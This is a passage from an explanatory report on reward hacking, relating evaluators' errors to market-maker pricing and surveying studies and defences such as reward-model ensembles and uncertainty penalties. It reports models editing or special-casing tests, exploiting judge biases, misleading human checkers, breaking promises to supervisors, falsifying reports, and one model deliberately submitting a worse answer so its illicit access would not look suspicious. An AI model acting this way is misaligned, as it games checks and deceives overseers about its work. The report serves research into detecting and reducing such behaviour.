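These experiments provide clearer evidence than SpecBench that skill can reduce exploitation, because the same model behaved differently after its success rate rose. But bluffing required no skill and every bluff already earned the full reward, so a more capable model could not become better at it.

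### Cheating by released models

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests released models in scenarios where an agent can cheat to finish an ordinary task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported more of the rates and some details of the method:

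| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The margins of error are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

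The fall in cheating from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 would be surprising if capability alone made models cheat. But it doesn't show that capability made them more honest, because developers can train new models not to cheat, or fix the evaluators that rewarded cheating in older ones. The tracker also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using, which has little to do with an evaluator overrating particular outputs.

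Other tests have given much higher rates. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks, and 37% of the successful attempts involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Only one model never cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on similar tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). These tasks may offer easier ways to cheat than Gray Swan's, so the rates are not comparable.

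Kouremetis found that a strict warning against cheating lowered the rate from 33% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some of the warnings. A warning does not make a model less capable, so much of the cheating must have depended on how the models understood the task or what they were willing to do.

Other comparisons suggest that more capable models do exploit their evaluators more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with more reasoning training reliably discovered and took shortcuts. Reasoning training makes models more capable, but it usually relies on automatic rewards, so it also gives them more practice at satisfying evaluators. NIST, the US standards agency, searched records of models attempting 40 security tasks and found four cases in which a model had used a solution from the internet. Three involved GPT-5 and one involved o3, both among the stronger models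 in the sample, but four cases are too few to establish a trend.

### Skill, knowledge and the size of the gap

Bottman and Oblomkov's rule can be extended to an evaluator that catches some bluffs. Let m be the share of bluffs that get past it. A bluff then earns mb on average, so honest work wins when pr is greater than mb. If r and b are equal, only p and m matter:

| | p | m | Training favors |
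|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.4 | 0.5 | Bluffing |
| Better at honest work | 0.6 | 0.5 | Honest work |
| Better at both | 0.6 | 0.7 | Bluffing |
| Better at both, with a stronger evaluator | 0.6 | 0.3 | Honest work |

The second and third policies are equally good at the task and face the same evaluator, so the capability gap is the same, yet training pushes them in opposite directions. In the logic puzzles, m was always 1 and only p could improve. In the traffic simulation, larger networks learned an exploit that scored higher on the proxy than any legitimate merge could.

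Exploitation therefore does not always grow when the policy pulls further ahead of its evaluator. These experiments better fit a narrower prediction, that more capability increases exploitation when it adds more to the rewards from exploiting the evaluator than to the rewards from honest work. They also fit the trading models' prediction that dealers lose more when their pricing errors are larger, since the same base policy exploited the weaker judge much more. But the rubric experiments used only two judges, so they cannot show whether exploitation grows in proportion to the errors or to their square.

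The trading models also predict that a trader who learns more about the errors will gain more, even without becoming more skillful. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) came close to testing this with more than 20,000 agents running on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that the evaluator had accepted, although their skill had not changed. But most agents also copied cheats labeled as rejected, so they were not simply responding to information about the evaluator's mistakes.

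## Does a policy know where its evaluator errs?

A policy can earn reward from its evaluator's mistakes without any information about them. This happens in blind selection, such as best-of-n sampling, where the winner's curse alone makes the highest-scoring answer likely to be overrated. In learned exploitation, training reinforces whatever the evaluator overrates, so the policy develops habits that fit the errors. With represented knowledge, the model acts on its beliefs about what its evaluator rewards.

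Suppose a dealer overpays for old coins. One seller brings a random box of goods and sells whatever gets the highest bid. A second has found that coins sell well and always brings them. A third has seen the dealer's price list and knows what coins are worth elsewhere. If the dealer starts overpaying for stamps instead, the first seller sells stamps at once, if the box has any. The second keeps bringing coins until enough bad sales change the habit. The third switches to stamps as soon as they hear about the change, before selling anything. Only the third seller resembles the insider in Kyle's model. To test whether a policy does too, researchers can change what it believes about the evaluator, without giving it new scores, and see whether its behavior changes.

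### Wrong answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is a well-known demonstration of learned exploitation. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks, then paid people to check the models' answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The checkers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to test a program the model had written.

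The checkers played no part in training. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

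| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Checkers' error rate | Approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In programming, approvals and the checkers' error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs.

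The policies had learned to exploit an automatic reward, and the same tricks worked on people. Such tricks can transfer when they exploit a weakness that the reward model shares with people, but not when they exploit random noise in one reward model's scores. In the reading task, the policies selected or invented evidence for wrong answers. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for.

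The models could have done all this without knowing that they were misleading anyone. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The same method had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model with a planted backdoor, but it did no better than chance on the new policies. Perhaps the policies had no internal sign of deception, or they had one that the probe wasn't built to detect.

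More recently, one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI used some of their outputs to fine-tune new models, which began mentioning creatures too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that hacks can also reinforce themselves within a single training run, because the policy generates its own training examples.

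### Finding a bias and exploiting it

Real evaluators have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell when a policy has discovered any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the biases themselves. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against a judge model and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They counted hacking as having started once the bonus was clearly inflating rewards and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

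They also used an odds ratio to measure how closely each feature was associated with good work during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio of 1 means no association. For example, if 20% of good answers and 32% of the others contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.47, for a ratio of 0.53.

| Training task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
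|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the policy began exploiting a bias sooner if the feature was more closely associated with good answers. Training that rewards good answers also makes their other features more common, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. But the comparison covers only three biases per task, and features also differ in how often the base policy produces them. In two other combinations of task and bias, hacking never began, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare. Rarity might also explain some of the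 delay for self-praise.

Once hacking had begun, its speed seems to have depended on how reliably the base model could produce the feature when asked. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, which the base model managed in 66% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. The size of the bonus made little difference to this speed. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A larger bonus would still mean more exploitation at any given prevalence, since each hack would receive more reward.

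Capability matters even after a policy has found an error in its evaluator, because the policy must also be able to produce what the evaluator overrates. Similarly, a trader who knows that a dealer overpays for coins still needs coins to sell.

### Tests the model can read

A model that can read the evaluator's tests doesn't need to discover their mistakes by trial and error. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. In one problem, the correct output was 2 and the altered test required 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions even if the tests were wrong, so any solution that passed was a cheat. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks based on real software projects.

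Cheating fell almost to zero when models did the same tasks with the tests hidden. This is not surprising, because a model is unlikely to satisfy an absurd requirement it cannot see. But models also did worse on the original benchmark when its tests were hidden, so the information that allowed them to cheat also helped them do honest work.

Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and stopped models from editing the tests. This worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. Models could still cheat in other ways, such as writing a program that recognizes a test's input and returns whatever the test requires. When models could see which tests had failed and try again, their average pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks also rose, from 33% to 38%.

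Models that could see the tests did not always cheat. On a set of shorter problems, changing the instructions but not the visible tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from more than 85% to 33%. More capable models generally cheated more in these experiments, but the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

### Documents about reward hacking

A model can also pick up ideas about evaluators from its training text. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, using two sets of invented documents. One set described Claude as driven to maximize reward and prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as serving users' intentions and never hacking. Both discussed reward hacking in general terms without demonstrating it.

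The researchers trained models on documents about either a hacking Claude or an honest Claude, then gave them tasks that invited cheating. One task asked for a favorable review of a phone, and the hack was to exaggerate its features or play down its faults. In a model labeled XL, the first set of documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while the second lowered it to 3.5%. In a version of Claude Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. Of the other models, one did not hack more after training on the first set, and another did not hack less after training on the second.

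Greater skill cannot explain the increases, because training on the documents made the models slightly less capable. For instance, they wrote correct Python functions less often. But the increases were small, and more realistic training afterward removed the most harmful ones, including the increase in attempts to overwrite a coding task's tests, which had gone from 0.02% to 0.09% of cases.

These experiments are also only indirect evidence of what a policy knows about its evaluator. The documents described how Claude behaves, so the models may have been imitating the Claude they had read about, which they could do without learning where a particular evaluator makes mistakes.

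### Opposite beliefs about the same grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of imitation by using documents that described what different authorities want but not how models respond. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model. They trained one on thousands of invented articles and memos in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while OpenAI's leaders want ordinary loops. They trained the other on documents with the two preferences swapped.

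Both copies then wrote code. If the first used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favor. If the model followed its leaders instead, the gap would be negative. The researchers call sensitivity to beliefs about the grader "reward-seeking".

The documents had to give the two authorities conflicting preferences because models tended to assume that what one wanted, the other wanted too. In an early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders learned from the documents that EU law favored comprehensions, and concluded that the leaders wanted them too. Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt would have caused a different problem, because models can recognize such a prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

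Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified the right authority, but for the user-pleasing model it leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of coding tasks. They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and leaders, changed much less.

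The choice between loops and comprehensions is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In the new documents, either the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty, or the other way around. The test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish the job. It broke the promise this often:

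| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The copies in each row started with the same abilities, so the difference between them comes from the documents. Further training made promise-breaking 47 points more common when the model believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 15 points less common when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave the same pattern.

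The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing therefore added little, and most of the gap came from the other copy's fall to 9%. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because they all emphasized honesty so heavily.

Training a model to exploit one evaluator can also make it more sensitive to beliefs about graders in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, had trained two models with rewards for passing tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the change was not limited to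 that behavior.

All the evidence about how reward-seeking develops during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on documents may also change more than the intended belief, though that would not easily explain why the gap grew mainly when the grader was one of the authorities. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints were just better at absorbing or recalling the documents, but concluded that this did not adequately explain the growth.

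The insider in Kyle's model uses whatever information is profitable, but the early checkpoint made much less use of its information than the late one did. If training makes a policy more inclined to act on what it already believes, its information advantage can therefore grow even when it learns nothing new about the evaluator.

Unlike a trader, the late checkpoint would presumably pursue a high score whether or not it deserved one. The documents were designed so that the highest-scoring action differed from the one its developers wanted. When the two actions are the same, a reward-seeking policy and an honest one would behave the same way.

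### What policies learn without help

Planting beliefs in a model shows what it would do with information about its evaluator, but in ordinary training the model has to get that information itself. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to detect reward-seeking. On some of these tests, the checkpoints searched for or opened the grading code in up to a third of samples.

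When METR, an independent evaluator, examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. Similarly, a trader might place small orders to find out what a dealer will pay before making a large trade.

A model can also take into account how closely people are likely to check its work. In one case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

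Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 come closer to showing that a model has information about where its evaluator errs. Researchers could use the model's internal activity alone to distinguish training environments that were easier to hack from harder ones, and the distinction became clearer during training. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its reward fell. Some of the reward may therefore have depended on that representation, although interfering with a model's internal activity can also make it worse at the task itself.

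How often such knowledge affects training is much less clear. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. But a model can be aware of a grader without knowing which outputs the grader overrates.

### Information or capability?

The largest effects in these experiments came from changing the information available to the policy. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating on impossible tasks, and copies of the same model with opposite beliefs about the grader differed by 78 points. By contrast, making the policy about five times larger barely changed exploitation in the experiments by Gao and colleagues and in the Scale AI rubric study.

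This favors information over size, but the comparison is uneven. Reversing everything a model believes about its grader is an extreme change, while a fivefold increase in size is modest by the standards of AI development, and there is no common scale for measuring the two. Among the experiments here, Hu and colleagues came closest to varying both by training models of several sizes on the same documents. Explicit reasoning about reward increased more in the larger models, but reward hacking did not increase steadily with size.

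A fairer experiment would train policies of several sizes against the same flawed evaluator and give half of them an accurate description of its mistakes. If the description helped large policies much more than small ones, the two causes would reinforce each other. The format bias suggests one way this could happen, because describing the required format would do little to help a policy that could not write it. The promise-breaking results suggest another, because the same belief had a much larger effect after more training.

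## Does penalizing uncertain rewards work like a bid-ask spread?

A dealer who worries about better-informed sellers bids less than its best estimate of what an asset is worth. Developers can do something similar with a reward model by estimating how uncertain each score is and lowering the reward for outputs with uncertain scores. Machine-learning researchers call this pessimism. It has reduced overoptimization in several experiments, but it doesn't help when a score is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low.

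### From a score to a bid

Developers usually estimate uncertainty by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and measuring how much they disagree about an output. The models can share data and differ only in random details of training, such as the order of the examples. For each output, the developer averages the models' scores, subtracts k times their standard deviation, and trains the policy on the result. A larger k lowers the reward, much as a more cautious market maker lowers the price it offers.

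In this invented example, three reward models score three outputs that the base policy produces equally often:

| Output | Three scores | Average | Standard deviation | Price at k = 1 | Price at k = 3 | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| B | 6, 7, 8 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 7 |
| C | 4, 8, 12 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | −1.8 | 4 |

C has the highest average, but only because one model gives it a 12. Subtracting one standard deviation ranks B first and C last. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, training on the plain averages would give C 71% of the probability and lower the average gold reward from 5.3 to 4.8. Training on the discounted scores would give B 65% and raise the average gold reward to 6.1. At k = 3 the discount is too large, and A scores higher than B, the better output.

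*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests two other versions. One uses the lowest score any member gives, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation. The lowest score would also select B here, as would subtracting half the variance.

Because ensembles take extra memory and computing time, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) calls for lighter estimates. One option is a Bayesian head. A reward model's last layer usually computes a weighted sum of an output's features, and a Bayesian version also tracks how uncertain each weight is. Suppose the model has learned that every extra hundred words adds 0.5 points, give or take 0.1. For an answer 2,000 words longer than usual, it would add 10 points with an uncertainty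 of 2. The uncertainty grows with distance from familiar answers, as it should. But it covers only the size of the weight, not the assumption that extra words keep helping, so even after subtracting three times the uncertainty (k = 3), the answer would still gain 4 points for its length.

### Why a uniform discount does nothing

A dealer who bids $2 less for everything will buy less, but subtracting 2 points from every score doesn't change what a policy learns.

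With a KL penalty, subtracting c from every score multiplies each output's factor e^(score/β) by the same number, e^(−c/β). That number cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so output C stays at 71%.

Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline, such as the average score, before each update. Output C scores 8 and the average is 6.7, so C is 1.3 points above average. The discount lowers both numbers by 2, which leaves the difference at 1.3. Group-normalized methods draw several responses to one prompt, subtract the group's average score and divide by its standard deviation. Scores of 5, 7 and 8 become −1.3, 0.3 and 1.1, and so do the discounted scores of 3, 5 and 6.

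Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived a formula that makes the same point about gold reward. For the best policy under a KL penalty,

change in gold reward = covariance of gold reward and e^(score/β) / (average of e^(score/β)),

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the base policy's outputs. Training therefore helps only if the outputs that gain probability tend to deserve it. A constant added to every score cancels in the fraction. In the example, the covariance is −0.5 with the plain averages and +0.8 with the discounted scores.

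The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because these methods compare responses to the same prompt. As a result, an uncertainty penalty sometimes has no effect on training. Suppose a prompt asks for a proof in a field that the evaluator was not trained on, and the ensemble's uncertainty is the same for every attempt. The penalty then lowers all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the differences between them unchanged.

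The same freedom causes a practical problem for ensembles. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that fitting to comparisons leaves each member free to add its own constant to every score for a prompt. If one member's scores are all 10 points higher than the others', a method that uses the lowest score will almost always ignore that member. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty during fitting that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

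*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the overall level of the scores can matter little. In its experiment, sets of rules decide whether an AI agent may take an action. A policy with 4 billion parameters had to explain each decision by citing which of ten features of the situation mattered. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program, the exact verifier, can work out which features matter in each. The researchers trained policies against verifiers they had degraded in known ways, and also scored every explanation with the exact verifier.

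One degraded verifier used an outdated copy of the rules. Late in training, its scores were about 0.31 too low in one run and 0.38 too low in another, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The policies still reached true rewards of 0.875 and 0.840, compared with 0.838 and 0.905 for policies trained against the exact verifier. The outdated verifier usually ranked explanations correctly, and the low scores did no measurable harm. Another verifier checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Almost every explanation did and therefore scored 1, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

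### Averaging or penalizing?

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' overoptimization experiments, but used ensembles of five reward models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the reward models in the main experiments had 44 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

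In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. Using the lowest score or subtracting the variance eliminated overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, these methods alone only reduced overoptimization, but adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

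Some of these gains come from averaging, which makes scores more accurate even without pessimism. If five models make independent mistakes of the same typical size, the mistakes in their average are about 55% smaller. Coste and colleagues also found large gains from the plain average, though it still led to overoptimization with flipped labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between the plain average and the average minus one standard deviation, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it. The evidence that ensembles help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the discount does.

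Eisenstein and colleagues also tested where useful disagreement between reward models comes from. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. On familiar data, all 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate. On new outputs, they disagreed more if they came from different pretraining runs, and training a policy against one of them increased the disagreement. On a summarization task, a larger model judged the output selected by a single reward model to be better than the base policy's output 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% for ensembles whose members came from different runs. The ensembles that worked best are also the least practical, because pretraining several models is expensive.

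### Mistakes that every member makes

Even the ensembles with separate pretraining had weaknesses that policies exploited. About 8% of responses in a chatbot's preference data were formatted as lists, but after training against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's responses were. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so there was little disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

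Monteiro Paes and colleagues likewise proved that if the errors of the reward models in an ensemble average out to zero, training on the models' average approaches the result of training on the gold reward as the ensemble grows. If the models share a bias, the average converges on that bias instead.

Suppose each model's error has a shared part and an individual part, both with a standard deviation of 1. A single model's total error then has a standard deviation of 1.4. Averaging five models lowers it to 1.1, and adding more models can't lower it below 1. The disagreement between models depends only on the individual part, so it would be the same if the shared errors were ten times as large.

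One of the degraded verifiers in experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing every feature always passes this test, so the policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. By the end of training, the verifier's average score was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Five copies of this verifier would have agreed perfectly, so a penalty based on their disagreement would have subtracted nothing. The researchers recommend lowering the score for irrelevant features, but that fix requires knowing what the verifier's mistake is.

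Random mistakes also did harm. A verifier that misread each feature 15% of the time left the true reward at 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another. An ensemble would probably help more here, because independent misreadings average out.

The researchers also found that, for the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that scored too high on average did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, but the error range was 1.0 to 10.5. Padding lowered the true reward in all ten repeat runs, by 0.017 to 0.096 relative to training with the exact verifier, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. The researchers advise developers who must choose between the two to use a verifier that scores too low. The experiment with the outdated rules suggests that this will help only if the low scores fall on the right outputs.

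### When disagreement marks the mistake

Uncertainty penalties work best when the evaluator is most uncertain about the outputs that it overrates. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states this as an assumption and reports some of the most dramatic results. An agent moves around a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. The grid also contains traps, which pay 4 points per visit although the true objective penalizes them. Singha's method divides each action's estimated value by

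1 + λ × (α × model disagreement + β × annotator disagreement),

where λ, α and β are constants chosen in advance. Model disagreement is the spread among five estimates of the action's value, and annotator disagreement is the spread among three simulated human raters. In the largest grid, the method cut trap visits over the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274, or by 93.6%.

The simulation made the traps easy to detect. One of the three raters had random errors with a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so the raters disagreed more at the traps. This does not explain the whole effect, because in a smaller test the discount reduced trap visits from about 16 to 4 per episode using only the disagreement among the agent's own estimates. Using both kinds of disagreement, it reduced visits to nearly zero. Measuring the disagreement without discounting for it barely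 helped.

It is less clear whether the agent reached the goal. Its average true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0. But each step subtracts 0.1 points and an episode in the smallest grid lasts up to 40 steps, so an agent that avoided the trap but never reached the goal would also get −4.0. The return the agent observed, 9.1, looks more like that of an agent that reached the goal.

Dividing by uncertainty would also be a problem for ordinary reward models, because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary. Dividing an uncertain score of 8 by 2 lowers the price to 4, as intended, but dividing an uncertain score of −8 by 2 raises it to −4. Singha proves that more uncertainty lowers the price only when the estimated value is positive.

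### Caution without an uncertainty estimate

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found a way to be pessimistic without estimating the uncertainty of each score. They start from the evaluator's mean squared error on the base policy's outputs, which can be low even when the evaluator makes a large mistake on a rare output. For example, if the evaluator overrates one output in 10,000 by one point and is right about the rest, its mean squared error is only 0.0001. Best-of-10 will almost never draw the overrated output, but best-of-10,000 has a 63% chance of drawing it. Huang and colleagues proved that the loss from best-of-n selection can grow with the square root of the product of n and the mean squared error.

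Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in an output's probability more heavily. The best policy then multiplies each output's base probability by

(score − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. A mistakenly high score on a rare output therefore does less damage. In the earlier table of ten outputs, the best setting of this penalty (β = 2) gives the overrated output J 29% of the probability and an average gold reward of 6.95. The best average with a KL penalty is about 6.4. This method also ignores uniform discounts, because λ falls by the same amount as the scores.

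Huang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed β, their guarantee holds no matter how many responses the system draws. In one test, they used a small reward model to select answers to grade-school math problems from 8,192 attempts. Ordinary best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With better reward models, the two methods' results were often too close to tell apart. On the same problems, one larger reward model improved accuracy by 13.1% with best-of-n and 12.4% with the pessimistic method. The comparison somewhat favored the pessimistic method because the researchers used the best β for each task but did not tune n.

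### What a spread covers

In the 0-or-1 market of Glosten and Milgrom, the spread equals the fraction of traders who are informed. If nobody is informed, the dealer can safely buy and sell at 0.50, even though it doesn't know whether the asset is worth 0 or 1. An uncertainty penalty would be largest in that case. The spread protects the dealer against traders who know more than it does, whereas a penalty based on an ensemble depends only on how much the ensemble's members disagree.

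In ordinary training, the strength of selection is the closest equivalent to the share of informed traders. In the earlier example of outputs that all deserve a 5, the evaluator overrates the best-scoring output out of 100 by more than the best-scoring output out of 10. A developer who wanted accurate scores for the winners would therefore need a larger k when selection is stronger. But the errors have the same standard deviation for every output, so a larger k would lower every score by the same amount. The developer could score the winner exactly right and still select the same output, whereas a dealer who gets the price right stops losing money.

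When uncertainty differs between outputs, the break-even price is not simply the score minus a penalty. Suppose the gold rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a variance of 4, and the evaluator's errors follow bell curves centered on zero. The expected gold reward is then

5 + (score − 5) × 4/(4 + variance of the error).

An output with a score of 9 and an error variance of 4 is worth 7.0 on average. One with a score of 8 and an error variance of 1 is worth 7.4, so it should be selected instead. An output with a score of 1 and an error variance of 4 is worth 3, but an uncertainty penalty would lower its score below 1. If the developer estimates the averages and variances correctly, selecting the output with the highest break-even price does not overrate the selected output. Shared errors would make the variance estimates too small, so this pricing rule has the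 same weakness as the penalty.

Competition also stops a dealer from making the spread too wide, whereas developers have to choose k themselves. Researchers can tune k against a gold reward in experiments, but a developer who had the gold reward for every output would not need the penalty. Like a dealer's fixed spread, a value of k that works against a weak policy may be too small for one that finds larger errors.

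The discounted score is still fixed, so the policy can exploit it too. Training favors outputs that the whole ensemble overrates. Similarly, if a dealer bid low for unfamiliar stocks, sellers would look for familiar ones that it overpriced. Ensembles therefore make some kinds of exploitation harder, but the policy can still find others, such as writing lists or long summaries.

### Good work at a discount

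The reward for an unusual output can be uncertain because the output is good or bad in a way that is new to the evaluator. Suppose an ensemble gives a standard proof an average of 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an original, better proof an average of 9 with a standard deviation of 2. If both averages are right, subtracting one standard deviation (k = 1) lowers the rewards to 7.5 and 7.0, and training favors the worse proof.

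Because people's choices are noisy, an answer that appears in only a few comparisons can easily look much better or worse than it is. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) proved in *Sail into the Headwind* that many common training methods can adopt a poor answer that won by luck or abandon a good one that lost by luck. Lowering the reward for rarely compared answers helps with the first mistake but makes the second worse.

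One method deals with good answers that lost by luck. It gradually adjusts the preference labels so that poorly supported comparisons stop pushing the policy in either direction, and the policy keeps more of what it learned earlier in training. Combined with a pessimistic method for bad answers that won by luck, it scored up to 13 points higher than DPO, a common method that trains directly on comparisons, on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0.

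A dealer who bids too little for good assets loses business and may notice, but a developer who under-rewards good outputs sees fewer of them as training goes on, and so has less chance to discover the mistake. Under-rewarding may also do more harm as policies become more capable, because they can probably do more good work that looks unlike anything in the evaluator's training data.

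## When should an evaluator refuse to score an output?

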